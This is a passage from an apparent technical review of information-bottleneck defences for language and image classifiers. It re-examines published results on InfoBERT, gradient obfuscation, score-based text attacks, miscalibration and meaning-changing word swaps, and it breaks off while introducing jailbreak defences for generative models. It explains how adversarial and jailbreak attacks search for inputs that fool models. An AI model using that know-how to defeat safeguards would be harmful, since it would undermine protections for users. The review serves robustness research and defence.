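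For RoBERTa without FreeLB, InfoBERT's reported gain over ordinary fine-tuning is 3.6 points (53.7% to 57.3%), but the baseline appears to be wrong. Ordinary RoBERTa scores 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% on the three rounds, and the average of these scores, weighted by the number of questions in each round, is 55.0%, not 53.7%. The same calculation reproduces every other overall score in this comparison to within 0.1 points. If the round scores are correct, InfoBERT's gain is 2.3 points, a little under two standard errors.

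The correction also affects the earlier comparison of bottleneck penalties, which used the same baseline of 53.7%. With the corrected baseline, the penalty on word embeddings would have gained 1.2 points instead of 2.5, and the penalty on the sentence representation would have gained almost nothing.

### Distracting sentences

For question answering, Wang and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on ordinary SQuAD passages and tested it on the two versions of Adversarial SQuAD. The table gives F1 scores in per cent.

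| Training | Ordinary passages | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5 | 72.9 | 80.6 |
| FreeLB | 93.8 | 76.3 | 82.3 |
| ALUM | not reported | 75.5 | 81.4 |
| InfoBERT | 93.5 | 78.5 | 84.6 |
| InfoBERT and FreeLB | 93.7 | 78.0 | 83.6 |

InfoBERT's gain on AddSent was 5.6 points, larger than any of its overall gains on ANLI. Its gain on AddOneSent, the milder test, was 4.0 points. Wang and colleagues do not give the number of AddSent questions, but even with only 1,000, the accompanying rise in exact answers, from 66.6% to 72.9%, would be about three standard errors.

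The F1 score on ordinary passages did not change, so general improvement at question answering cannot explain these gains. They are also surprising for a method meant to make representations less sensitive to wording. The anchoring term may be responsible. For question answering, Wang and colleagues gave it the same weight as for inference but made the bottleneck penalty a thousand times weaker. Yeh and Chen had also already improved scores on this dataset by raising mutual information. However, Wang and colleagues did not test the two regularisers separately on question answering.

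### Saved TextFooler attacks

Wang and colleagues built a set of word-substitution attacks by running TextFooler against ordinary BERT-large and RoBERTa-large on 1,000 examples sampled from each of SNLI and MNLI. They then tested every model on the resulting texts. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The MNLI results are for the half of the test data from the same genres as the training data, and the other half gave similar results.

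| Model | Training | SNLI, made against BERT | SNLI, made against RoBERTa | MNLI, made against BERT | MNLI, made against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 0.0 | 44.9 | 0.0 | 57.0 |
| BERT | InfoBERT | 36.7 | 45.4 | 43.5 | 57.2 |
| BERT | FreeLB | 46.6 | 50.5 | 60.0 | 64.0 |
| BERT | InfoBERT and FreeLB | 50.8 | 52.6 | 61.3 | 65.6 |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 56.6 | 19.4 | 68.1 | 24.9 |
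| RoBERTa | InfoBERT | 59.8 | 42.5 | 69.8 | 50.3 |
| RoBERTa | FreeLB | 60.4 | 41.2 | 70.3 | 49.5 |
| RoBERTa | InfoBERT and FreeLB | 62.3 | 43.4 | 73.2 | 56.9 |

On adversarial SNLI texts designed to fool BERT, InfoBERT raised BERT's accuracy from 0.0% to 36.7%. On those designed to fool RoBERTa, it raised BERT's accuracy only from 44.9% to 45.4%. Similarly, RoBERTa gained 23.1 points on texts designed to fool RoBERTa and 3.2 points on those designed to fool BERT. Across SNLI and both halves of MNLI, InfoBERT's average gain was about 34 points when the attack had targeted the same type of model and about 1.5 points when it had targeted the other type.

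The large gains mostly reflect an unfair baseline. An undefended BERT scores exactly 0.0% on the texts made against it because every one of them fools its particular weights. TextFooler stops altering a text as soon as the predicted label changes, so many of the texts end up just past the model's decision boundary. Retraining moves the boundary slightly, which puts some of these texts back on the correct side. If retraining raised the correct label's score as often as it lowered it, the retrained model would classify up to half of these borderline texts correctly without being any more robust.

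The missing control is a second ordinary BERT, fine-tuned with a different random seed. *Adversarial GLUE*, a later benchmark, provides something close to it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) kept only automatically generated word-level attacks that fooled all three of their target models (a BERT, a RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTas), then tested ordinary models trained with new seeds. On the TextFooler examples, the new BERT scored 42.0% and the new RoBERTa 56.5%, averaged over five tasks. These figures are not directly comparable with those for SNLI, because most of the tasks have two possible answers and people had also filtered the examples. Even so, they show that a new seed alone can produce a rise as large as InfoBERT's 36.7 points.

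Comparing InfoBERT with a model that the attack did not target is fairer. Texts made against RoBERTa allow such a comparison between two versions of BERT, and InfoBERT's gains there are within sampling error. Comparing FreeLB with and without InfoBERT is also fair, because the attack targeted neither model. The combination scored higher than FreeLB alone in all twelve comparisons, by 3.0 points on average, which is the best evidence in the table that the regularisers help. A single difference has a standard error of about 2 points, and the comparisons share many source sentences, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be chance.

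FreeLB raised accuracy on texts made against the other type of model by 4.6 points on average, compared with 1.5 for InfoBERT. It also helped BERT more on texts made against BERT, with 46.6% accuracy on SNLI compared with 36.7% for InfoBERT.

A fixed set of adversarial texts can measure how well a model resists attacks prepared on another model. This matters when an attacker cannot query the deployed system and must prepare texts on a public model instead. An attacker who can query InfoBERT would not reuse substitutions chosen for an ordinary BERT, but would search for words that InfoBERT itself is vulnerable to changes in. A fixed set can't measure how well InfoBERT resists that search.

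Some of the saved texts also have the wrong label. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, citing a case where TextFooler replaces "stand" with "position" and loses the information that the girls are standing. They expect InfoBERT to do better once such cases are removed. But even their list of valid attacks includes a doubtful one. The premise describes a young boy playing in sandy water, and the hypothesis changes from "There is a boy in the water" to "There is a man in the water". The model changes its answer from entailment to contradiction, which is arguably correct, yet a model that ignores the change in meaning and still answers entailment is the one scored as correct.

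### Attacks checked by people

*Adversarial GLUE* can test that expectation because it removes most of the invalid cases. It covers five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests: sentiment (SST-2), paraphrase (QQP) and three kinds of inference (MNLI, RTE and QNLI). Wang, Xu and colleagues applied 14 attack methods, including word swaps, typing errors, rewritten sentences, distracting additions and examples written by people. Word-level attacks could change at most 15% of the words. Five people then labelled each automatically altered text that had passed the earlier filters. A text stayed in the benchmark only if at least four of them agreed on a label and that label matched the original.

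Few attacks passed the filters, which removed 97.6% of TextFooler's successful attacks on MNLI. About 43% failed to fool the other target models, another 46% exceeded the limit on changed words, and annotators rejected over three quarters of the rest. On SST-2, annotators rejected about 63% of the texts that reached them. The texts annotators saw had already fooled three models, so they were probably more likely than a typical attack to have changed the meaning. Even so, the rejection rates suggest that many texts that transfer from one model to another have doubtful labels.

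On the cleaner data, InfoBERT did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. RoBERTa-large averaged 46.0% with InfoBERT and 50.2% with ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 50.5% with FreeLB and 53.7% with SMART. Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that existing robust training methods bring "only incremental" improvement. Five of these researchers, including lead author Boxin Wang, had also co-written the InfoBERT paper, so they had no obvious reason to make the method look bad.

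| Task | Test items | Ordinary | InfoBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1,420 | 58.5 | 47.6 |
| MNLI | 1,864 | 45.2 | 45.8 |
| RTE | 304 | 45.4 | 39.5 |
| QNLI | 968 | 52.5 | 54.9 |
| QQP | 422 | 49.5 | 42.4 |

The table gives RoBERTa's scores in per cent. The MNLI figure averages accuracy on its two halves, and the QQP figure averages accuracy and F1. InfoBERT's drop of 10.9 points on SST-2 is about six standard errors, so the choice of test sentences cannot explain it. The gains on MNLI and QNLI are within sampling error.

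Poor tuning may explain part of the result. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried several settings for InfoBERT and reported its best accuracy on both ordinary development data and the adversarial test set. Choosing settings on the test set should favour InfoBERT, but they report only a batch size and a learning rate, not the weights of the two regularisers. On ordinary RTE text, InfoBERT scored 74.0% and plain RoBERTa 86.6%. InfoBERT's ordinary scores on the other four tasks were about the same as RoBERTa's. Something evidently went wrong on RTE, which has only 2,490 training examples. Without RTE, InfoBERT is still 3.7 points behind on adversarial text.

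InfoBERT's losses came mainly from rewritten sentences, where it lost 5.9 points, and distracting additions, such as a random link or the phrase "and true is true", where it lost 10.4. Across the five kinds of word-level attack, InfoBERT and ordinary RoBERTa differed by no more than 1.6 points in either direction. InfoBERT did better on an arithmetic-based inference test, with 82 of 194 correct compared with RoBERTa's 55.

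The benchmark also includes small samples from the datasets that InfoBERT originally used. On 193 ANLI questions, InfoBERT answered 28 correctly, compared with 32 for ordinary RoBERTa. On 57 examples adapted from Adversarial SQuAD, InfoBERT answered 25 correctly, compared with 20 for RoBERTa. Both samples are too small to confirm or overturn the original results.

Switching to a different pretrained model helped more than any of these defences. With ordinary fine-tuning, DeBERTa-large, a later model from Microsoft, scored 60.9% on the benchmark, 10.7 points above RoBERTa. SMART, the most successful defence, raised RoBERTa's score by 3.5 points.

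### Attacks on InfoBERT itself

Li and colleagues included InfoBERT in their benchmark of defences, in which each attack searches for text that fools the specific model being tested. They used BERT as the base model and attacked 1,000 texts per dataset. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Ordinary | 94.5 | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 |
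| AG News | InfoBERT | 95.1 | 31.8 | 36.3 | 42.4 |
| AG News | FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 43.9 |
| AG News | FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 55.9 | 41.8 |
| IMDB | Ordinary | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| IMDB | InfoBERT | 92.0 | 19.2 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
| IMDB | FreeLB | 93.0 | 29.4 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| IMDB | FreeLB++ | 93.2 | 45.3 | 42.9 | 39.9 |

InfoBERT improved on ordinary fine-tuning under every attack, by 12.7 to 15.2 points on AG News and by 5.5 to 8.9 on IMDB. These gains are well outside sampling error, and accuracy on clean text did not fall. These results are stronger evidence of robustness than those on the saved TextFooler texts, because here a defended model cannot score higher merely by differing from the model the attack originally targeted.

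It is less clear that the information-based terms caused the improvement. Li and colleagues classify InfoBERT as adversarial training with bounded perturbations, which suggests that they ran it with such perturbations. In that case, FreeLB is the better baseline. On AG News the two were close, with differences of +0.2, +3.4 and −1.5 points. On IMDB, InfoBERT was about 10 points worse under all three attacks, a gap of roughly five or more standard errors.

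Li and colleagues obtained larger gains by changing the adversarial training. Their method, FreeLB++, removes FreeLB's usual limit on perturbation size and takes more steps, 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB, so training covers a wider region of the embedding space. It beat InfoBERT by about 20 points on AG News and 26 on IMDB under TextFooler. The FreeLB baseline in the InfoBERT paper used only three steps and a perturbation norm of at most 0.3, so Wang and colleagues may have compared InfoBERT with a weak version of the main competing method.

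The size of InfoBERT's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning also depends heavily on the setup. On AG News under TextFooler, it was 12.7 points in this benchmark but 55.9 points in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, who limited the attack to fewer words.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) made a more recent comparison, with other datasets and larger samples. In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, they attacked BERT-base models on the entire test sets of six tasks, using the TextAttack library's default settings. Their own method, PuRe, also discards information but does not use mutual information. For each text, it finds the single direction that accounts for most of the content of the final-layer token vectors and subtracts each vector's component along it. Frequent words such as "the" tend to lie along this direction, and Wang, Xiao and colleagues suspect that attackers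 can exploit it.

The table gives percentage accuracy under the TextFooler attack. SST-2, MR and CR are sentiment tasks, SUBJ separates subjective from objective sentences, MRPC tests paraphrase and SICK tests inference.

| Dataset | Ordinary | InfoBERT | FreeLB | PGD | PuRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 10.8 | 12.6 | 30.4 |
| MR | 5.4 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 11.4 | 25.9 |
| CR | 4.0 | 10.1 | 11.7 | 14.6 | 37.2 |
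| SUBJ | 25.3 | 35.7 | 44.4 | 46.9 | 67.9 |
| MRPC | 2.3 | 5.2 | 11.5 | 9.9 | 17.2 |
| SICK | 20.8 | 27.0 | 28.1 | 37.2 | 38.7 |

Wang, Xiao and colleagues also used TextBugger and PWWS, which makes 18 comparisons in all. InfoBERT beat ordinary fine-tuning in every one, by 5.6 points on average. But PGD, the plain form of adversarial training, beat InfoBERT in all 18, and FreeLB beat it in all but the three on MR. On clean text, InfoBERT matched or exceeded ordinary fine-tuning on five of the six tasks and fell 0.2 points short on SST-2.

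These results support a modest benefit over no defence, but they do not show that adding information-based terms to adversarial training is better than adversarial training alone. The InfoBERT runs again apparently included adversarial steps, since Wang, Xiao and colleagues set their number to five when measuring speed. With that setting, training InfoBERT took 3.8 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 2.6 times for FreeLB and 3.3 for PGD. The originally reported saving in training time of a third to a half relative to FreeLB applied to InfoBERT without FreeLB's repeated steps.

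Subtracting the dominant direction explains only part of PuRe's lead. On SST-2, it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 6.3% to only 10.3%. Changing how token vectors are combined into a sentence representation gave 16.1% on its own, and the two changes together gave 30.4%. Replacing PuRe's randomised calculation of the dominant direction with an exact one reduced the combined result to 24.5%. Some of PuRe's robustness may therefore come from random variation that disrupts the attacker's search, and stronger attacks can test this.

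Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested only models below a billion parameters, and the ANLI and Adversarial GLUE scores above come from models released by 2021, so none of these figures applies to the much larger models now in use. Newer pretraining alone did not make a small model robust, however. The same researchers fine-tuned a small version of Qwen2.5, a generative model from 2024, on SST-2. It was 93.5% accurate on clean text and 5.7% accurate under TextFooler, slightly below the 6.3% of an ordinary BERT.

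## Whether the gains survive stronger attacks

A model can stay accurate under attack because no adversarial input exists within the attacker's limits, or because the attack fails to find one. The model is robust only in the first case, but its accuracy under attack can be the same in both. On images, much of the apparent robustness that earlier work credited to bottlenecks came from attacks missing adversarial inputs that existed. Text attacks search differently, so this result may not hold for text, but they can also miss adversarial inputs.

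### How a gradient attack fails

PGD uses the gradient to find changes that raise the loss. Gradient obfuscation occurs when a model resists such attacks because its gradients are uninformative, though adversarial inputs still exist. The loss may be so flat around an input that rounding errors determine the gradient's direction, or so jagged that the search gets stuck on a minor peak. If the model adds random noise, each gradient reflects a single draw of that noise, and successive steps partly cancel.

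In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described five common signs of obfuscation, which Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, list as follows:

1. One-step attacks do more damage than attacks with many steps.
2. Black-box attacks, which cannot see inside the model, do more damage than white-box attacks, which can.
3. Attacks with no limit on the size of the change still fail on some inputs.
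4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples.
5. Raising the limit on the size of the change does not raise the success rate.

In most of these, an attacker with more information or freedom does no better than a weaker one. That should not happen if the search works, since a many-step attack, for example, could always stop after its first step.

Researchers now also use standard sets of attacks, such as Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, which combines four. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the nearest point at which the label changes, and one, Square Attack, tries random changes without using gradients. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models and measured lower accuracy than before in all but one case, often by over 10 points. A fixed set of attacks is not enough, however. A 2019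 checklist by Carlini and colleagues, cited in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), also includes adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the defence, and evidence that each attack has run long enough to converge.

### Image bottlenecks under many restarts

Korshunova and colleagues applied such checks to bottleneck models. One of them, Alemi, was lead author on the original variational bottleneck paper. For handwritten digits they closely followed the original design, with a bottleneck of 256 numbers and predictions either averaged over 12 noisy samples or computed from the mean. They compared this design with an ordinary network of the same shape and trained ten models for each setting. All had clean accuracy between 98.2% and 98.9%.

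The first test used a one-step attack that moves every pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. The bottleneck models kept much more accuracy than the ordinary ones, as Alemi and colleagues had found, but some bottleneck models scored above 10% even at ε = 0.5. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an attacker who can change each by 0.5 can turn every image the same solid grey. No classifier can then do better than guessing among ten digits, so a score above 10% shows that the attack missed changes that would have lowered accuracy further.

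The next attack was PGD with ε = 0.2 and 40 steps of 0.01. The steps total 0.4, the full width of each pixel's allowed range, so a single run could in principle reach any allowed image. Korshunova and colleagues repeated the attack from different random starting points and counted an image as correctly classified only if the model survived every run. As they added restarts, accuracy fell to zero. For example, if each run had an independent 5% chance of fooling the model on any given image, one run would leave 95% accuracy and 100 runs would leave 0.6%. At ε = 0.1, with enough restarts, the bottleneck models were less robust than the ordinary network.

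They also tested the conditional entropy bottleneck, a variant by Fischer and Alemi, on CIFAR-10 photographs. It replaces the single reference distribution r(t) with one Gaussian per class, so it penalises only I(X;T|Y), the information T carries about X once the label Y is known. Fischer and Alemi had reported that it could beat adversarial training under PGD attacks with no loss of clean accuracy.

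Under a standard 20-step PGD attack, however, some of the undefended networks also beat an adversarially trained network with a published score of 45.8%. Those undefended networks had no bottleneck or other regularisation and had trained for 1,000 epochs. Such long training may have made them extremely confident, which flattens the loss, but Korshunova and colleagues do not test this explanation. Whatever the cause, the attack was too weak to compare defences.

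A further test combined two versions of PGD from AutoAttack with MultiTargeted, which tries each wrong class in turn. Together the attacks ran for at least 3,000 steps per image, counting restarts. Every undefended network fell to 0% accuracy. The conditional bottleneck models varied widely between random seeds, and the best kept 15.8%. These results exclude runs that collapsed to chance accuracy during training, mostly at the strongest penalty, so they overstate the robustness someone training such a model should expect.

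Even the 15.8% is uncertain, because an attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness. Korshunova and colleagues plotted the loss around test images for their best model and found flat regions of the kind that can make gradient attacks fail. They suggest that the differences between seeds may come from poor initialisation and the difficulty of training bottlenecks, but that some may arise because the attack failed.

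"A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models" concludes that bottlenecks alone are not a strong defence and that gradient obfuscation probably inflated earlier results. It describes its experiments as inconclusive on whether a bottleneck makes a network more robust than an undefended one. The apparent gain disappeared on images of digits, but some models did clearly better than the baseline on photographs. The paper doesn't settle whether some settings reliably produce these better models, or whether bottlenecks would help more when combined with adversarial training or a penalty on the curvature of the loss.

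One explanation for why the gains may not survive stronger attacks comes from work on a related generative model, and it also applies to text. A bottleneck penalty is an average over ordinary training inputs, so it does not control what the encoder does with inputs unlike them, and an attacker can search for those inputs.

### Later bottlenecks for images

Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, cite this criticism and report that their method passes checks for obfuscation. The method is meant to separate an image's content from its style. It adds noise to the features of a variational bottleneck, divides the change in output by the size of the noise for each draw, and penalises differences between these ratios.

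The table gives their accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10, with a small network and ε = 8/255.

| Training | Clean | White-box PGD | Black-box PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.06 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.0 |
| Variational bottleneck | 91.93 | 22.81 | 23.31 | 18.6 |
| Causal bottleneck | 91.76 | 35.89 | 36.02 | 28.7 |
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 85.39 | 61.20 | not reported | not reported |

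Their result of 28.7% under AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack, is better evidence than a result from a one-step test. The AutoAttack results also provide some support for the plain bottleneck, which reached 18.6% here and about 26% with larger networks, while undefended networks scored zero.

The obfuscation checks are less convincing. Hua and colleagues list four, but two are the same comparison between one-step and many-step attacks. A third tests whether white-box attacks do more damage than black-box ones. Under PGD they did, but by only 0.13 points, well within the reported variation. The plain bottleneck fails this check under the one-step attack, because accuracy was higher under the white-box attack (41.9%) than the black-box one (39.4%). The fourth check, which resembles the grey-image test, gave the expected result. Accuracy on digits fell to chance or below when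 they raised ε to 152/255.

Hua and colleagues report no restarts for their PGD test on digits, which is the more serious omission. They measured 41.8% accuracy for the plain bottleneck and 53.7% for their own method at ε = 50/255, or 0.196. Korshunova and colleagues reduced a similar bottleneck's accuracy to zero at almost exactly this limit by restarting PGD. Hua and colleagues also report 95.1% on digits under AutoAttack, but at ε = 8/255, less than a sixth of the limit in their PGD test. They call one of their attacks adaptive, but it is a standard Carlini and Wagner attack run for 20 steps, and they describe no changes to fit it to their defence.

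Even a model that passes all five checks may be obfuscating. Popovic and colleagues demonstrated this with Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that adds learned amounts of noise inside a network and whose developers had reported passing them. Popovic and colleagues attacked it with a gradient averaged over K draws z₁, …, z_K of the noise:

g = (1/K) Σ ∇ₓ L(x, z_k).

Averaging the gradient over K random draws of the noise is called expectation over transformation. With K = 25, the random error in the gradient is five times smaller than with one draw. All the networks were adversarially trained, so the baseline was already robust. On 100 classes of ImageNet at ε = 4/255, the baseline kept 50.9% accuracy under ordinary PGD and one noisy version kept 60.6%. Against averaged gradients, the noisy version kept only 44.5%, so an apparent gain of about 10 points became a loss of about 6. The same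 reversal occurred under PGD in all 16 comparisons, which covered two architectures. A variational bottleneck also adds noise to a layer, but Hua and colleagues report no attack that averages over that noise.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still uses similar checks to argue that another image defence does not obfuscate gradients, although it also uses AutoAttack. Some recent bottleneck work has been tested less thoroughly. In *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) designed a bottleneck for training data with wrong labels. They argue that it should in theory also resist attacks, because it uses the same compression penalty as earlier models, but they test it only against the one-step attack. On CIFAR-10 photographs with partly wrong training labels, their model was still 49.6% accurate at ε =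 0.2, compared with 36.6% for a plain variational bottleneck. That ε is over six times the usual limit for these photographs, and high accuracy under a large one-step attack is the pattern that proved misleading on digits.

*Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, July 2026) tests the information bottleneck combined with adversarial training, which Korshunova and colleagues had left open. It extends a method in which a small student network learns from a robust teacher, adding a second teacher trained only on ordinary images. The comparison on CIFAR-10 includes other bottleneck methods, all combined with adversarial training, and gives accuracy in per cent.

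| Training | Bottleneck | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (PGD) | No | 83.40 | 47.76 |
| TRADES, another form of adversarial training | No | 83.51 | 49.75 |
| RSLAD, learning from a robust teacher | No | 83.40 | 51.49 |
| HSIC penalty | Yes | 85.07 | 49.75 |
| InfoAT | Yes | 83.99 | 49.78 |
| Bottleneck distillation, one teacher | Yes | 83.62 | 51.78 |
| Bottleneck distillation, two teachers | Yes | 84.02 | 51.89 |

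The HSIC penalty scores the same as TRADES under AutoAttack and has better clean accuracy. Bottleneck distillation beats TRADES by 2 points, but another method that learns from a robust teacher but has no bottleneck comes within 0.4 points of the best result. With 10,000 test images, each score has a standard error of about 0.5 points, and Takahashi and colleagues report no repeated runs. The "compression" term in bottleneck distillation is a squared distance between the student's features and the teacher's, so it trains the student to imitate the teacher and does not directly limit how much the features reveal about the image. These results agree with those for InfoBERT under direct attack, where information-based terms added little to adversarial training.

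### Attacks that read scores

TextFooler and most of the other attacks used on text bottlenecks rely on the model's confidence scores rather than its gradients, so uninformative gradients don't affect them. This is a reason to trust the text results more than results from one-step attacks on images. But these attacks need informative scores just as PGD needs informative gradients. When Jin and colleagues replaced TextFooler's ranking of words with a random choice, the attack became much less effective. A defence that only scrambled the ranking could therefore look very robust.

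Noise in the model's output can make an attack rank words in the wrong order. Suppose that deleting one word lowers the confidence by 0.05 and deleting another lowers it by 0.02, and that each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. With one query per word, the attack ranks the two words wrongly about 24% of the time. Averaging 25 queries per word reduces the standard deviation to 0.006 and the misranking rate to about 1 in 5,000, but the attack then uses 25 times as many queries.

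Noise can also make a model look less robust than it is. An attack that tries 50 synonyms may stop at one that changed the predicted label only because of a lucky noise sample, and a new sample might restore the correct answer. Anyone testing a noisy model should classify each successful adversarial text several more times.

InfoBERT has no noise at test time, so noise cannot explain its gains. The sentence-level bottleneck may have kept its noise on during testing. If it did, some of its large gains may have come from the noise disrupting the attack's search for adversarial examples.

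Noise in a model's outputs confuses an attack more when queries are limited. Li and colleagues allowed 50 queries per word of text, which may be plenty against a deterministic model but too few for an attacker who has to average over noisy outputs. Even without noise, a cap can make a model look more robust when it only slows the search. On AG News, TextFooler needed three times as many queries against the sentence-level bottleneck as against InfoBERT. That would be a practical advantage against an attacker who pays for each query, but it does not show that adversarial texts are rarer. If accuracy keeps falling as the cap rises, the attack has not converged.

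Testing with several attacks only partly guards against overestimating robustness. The four attacks used by Zhang and colleagues draw their replacement words from different sources, but all of them rank words by changes in the model's scores and then replace them one at a time, so anything that disrupts the ranking can weaken all four.

Gradients still matter for training on text because methods such as FreeLB use them to find perturbed embeddings. If a bottleneck made the gradients uninformative, FreeLB would train the model on weak attacks. The available results don't suggest that this happened, since adding FreeLB to the sentence-level bottleneck improved all twelve scores under attack.

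### Extreme confidence

A score-based attack can also overstate the robustness of a deterministic model. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) studied language models whose confidence bears little relation to their accuracy. They found that this miscalibration, whether deliberate or accidental, interferes with the search for adversarial text and makes the models appear more robust. The apparent gain disappears once the attacker corrects the confidence scores.

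A two-class example shows how this can happen. Let s be the model's score for the correct label minus its score for the other, so that its confidence in the correct label is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s/τ)),

where τ is a number called the temperature, normally 1. Suppose s is 4 for the original text, 3 after deleting one word and 3.8 after deleting another. The confidence is 98.2%, 95.3% and 97.8% respectively, so the attack can tell that the first word matters more. Now multiply every score by 20. The three values of s become 80, 60 and 76, and a computer working in single precision rounds all three confidences to exactly 1. Both words then have an importance of zero, and the attack has to rank them blindly.

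The multiplication does not change any prediction, because s keeps the same sign, so every adversarial text that fooled the original model still fools the new one. Setting τ to 20 during the attack restores the original confidences and therefore the original ranking. Researchers with access to the scores can do this, though an outsider who sees only rounded confidences cannot. Raina and colleagues urge researchers to make temperature scaling a routine part of robustness tests. They also report that adjusting the temperature during training can improve genuine robustness, so a change in confidence does not always mean that a robustness gain is illusory.

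It is unclear whether text bottlenecks are miscalibrated in this way. Their penalties change the distances between representations, which can raise or lower confidence, and training for more epochs can also raise it. The studies that tested InfoBERT and the sentence-level bottleneck between 2020 and 2022 came before this warning, and none of their reported results appears to include temperature scaling. Raina and colleagues were mainly concerned with this problem in adversarial training, the usual baseline, so a fair comparison would recalibrate both methods.

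### Swaps that change the meaning

Stronger attacks are useful only if the original label is still correct for the altered text. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang, 2022) examined four widely used ways of choosing substitute words and found that a large fraction of the substitutes were ungrammatical or changed the meaning. Of the usual filters, requiring similar word or sentence vectors did not reliably exclude changes in meaning, and a grammar checker missed most wrongly inflected verbs.

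Human checks can also fail if raters are asked the wrong question. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) objects to asking people how "similar" two texts are, because texts that differ by only a few words may seem similar even when their meanings differ. For example, people would probably give "There is a boy in the water" and "There is a man in the water" a high similarity rating. The paper recommends asking directly whether the changes preserve the meaning, and setting a minimum average score for a valid attack. It also lists film reviews altered by TextFooler that break the attack's own stated requirements.

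Invalid swaps make every model look weaker than it is. They can also change the models' ranking, because the scoring favours a model that ignores changes in meaning. This is a particular concern for bottlenecks, because compression could produce such a model.

Removing invalid texts after the attack does not fully correct the score. Suppose an attack on 1,000 texts leaves 400 correctly classified and changes the model's prediction on 600, and people judge half of the successful changes invalid. Counting those 300 texts as correctly classified gives 70% accuracy. But the search stopped at the first change that worked, and might have found a valid one for some of the 300 had it continued. If the search would still fail on the other 400, accuracy under valid attacks is between 40% and 70%. Narrowing that range requires resuming the attack with the invalid substitutions excluded.

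### A test for a text bottleneck

A convincing test would have to rule out all of these explanations together. It could proceed as follows:

1. Train the bottleneck and its rivals with at least five random seeds each. Include a control with the same narrow layer and noise but β = 0, as well as ordinary adversarial training.
2. Attack every trained model directly. For noisy models, run the attack once with the noise off and once with scores averaged over many draws, and check each successful text with fresh noise.
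3. Recalibrate every model on ordinary text and repeat the attack at several temperatures.
4. Raise the limits on queries and changed words until more queries no longer lower accuracy, and report the whole curve.
5. On short texts, try every allowed single swap.
6. Run each model on the texts made against the others.
7. Ask people who don't know which model a text fooled whether its meaning and label are unchanged, then resume the search wherever they reject a change.

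A text should count as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under every valid attack. Korshunova and colleagues used this rule for restarts.

Trying every word swap avoids the ranking problem because it needs only the predicted label. A twelve-word sentence with 50 candidates per word has 600 single swaps, about as many queries as TextFooler used on a long film review. There are 165,000 possible pairs of swaps, which is still feasible for a small sample. If the exhaustive search finds many successful single swaps that TextFooler missed, the model's scores were misdirecting TextFooler's search.

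Transferred texts, which were made to fool another model, provide a similar check. They should rarely fool a model that survives a thorough direct attack on the same sentences. If they often do, the direct attack is missing weaknesses, as it is when a black-box attack on images beats a white-box one. Resisting transferred texts is weak evidence of robustness on its own, as InfoBERT's uneven results on saved TextFooler attacks showed.

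Published studies have taken some of these steps separately. Zhang and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Wang, Xiao and colleagues generated new adversarial examples against each model. Zhang and colleagues also averaged over three seeds, removed the limit on changed words for SST-2, and included the β = 0 control for one dataset and one attack. Wang and colleagues tested InfoBERT on adversarial texts transferred between BERT and RoBERTa but did not attack InfoBERT itself with TextFooler. In *Adversarial GLUE*, people checked the labels, but the adversarial set was fixed.

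No published test of a text bottleneck appears to have averaged over noise, recalibrated the models or tried every swap. The first two would need no new training method for the sentence-level bottleneck. Zhang and colleagues have released their code, so another team could retrain the model, turn off its noise, adjust the temperature and rerun the same four attacks.

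## Bottlenecks for generative language models

A generative language model's output Y is a whole answer instead of a label, so a bottleneck can discard much less information about the prompt. If knowing the prompt removes 1 bit of uncertainty from each token of a 200-token answer, a sufficient T must carry at least 200 bits about the prompt, far more than the single bit in a film-review label.

An optimal encoder can merge two prompts only if they have the same answer probabilities, and few pairs of prompts do. Swapping "film" for "movie" in a request for a plot summary may change the answer slightly, because the model tends to repeat the user's word. When the user asks for a translation, nearly every word matters, and a strong penalty could remove a name or date that belongs in the answer.

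Generative models also face different attacks. In a jailbreak, an attacker words a harmful request so that a model trained to refuse it complies, and may add or rewrite any amount of text to do so. Compression is easier to justify here because one short refusal is the right answer to thousands of harmful prompts. The optimal encoder could therefore give them all the same representation, though it would still have to keep the details of ordinary prompts.

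### Choosing which prompt tokens to keep

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Your LLMs with Information Bottleneck*, compress the prompt itself. Their defence, IBProtector, replaces some of its tokens with full stops before the protected model reads it. The objective is to minimise

α I(X;X_sub) − I(Y;X_sub),

where X_sub is the part of the prompt that remains, Y is the expected answer and α does the job of β. Training works as follows:

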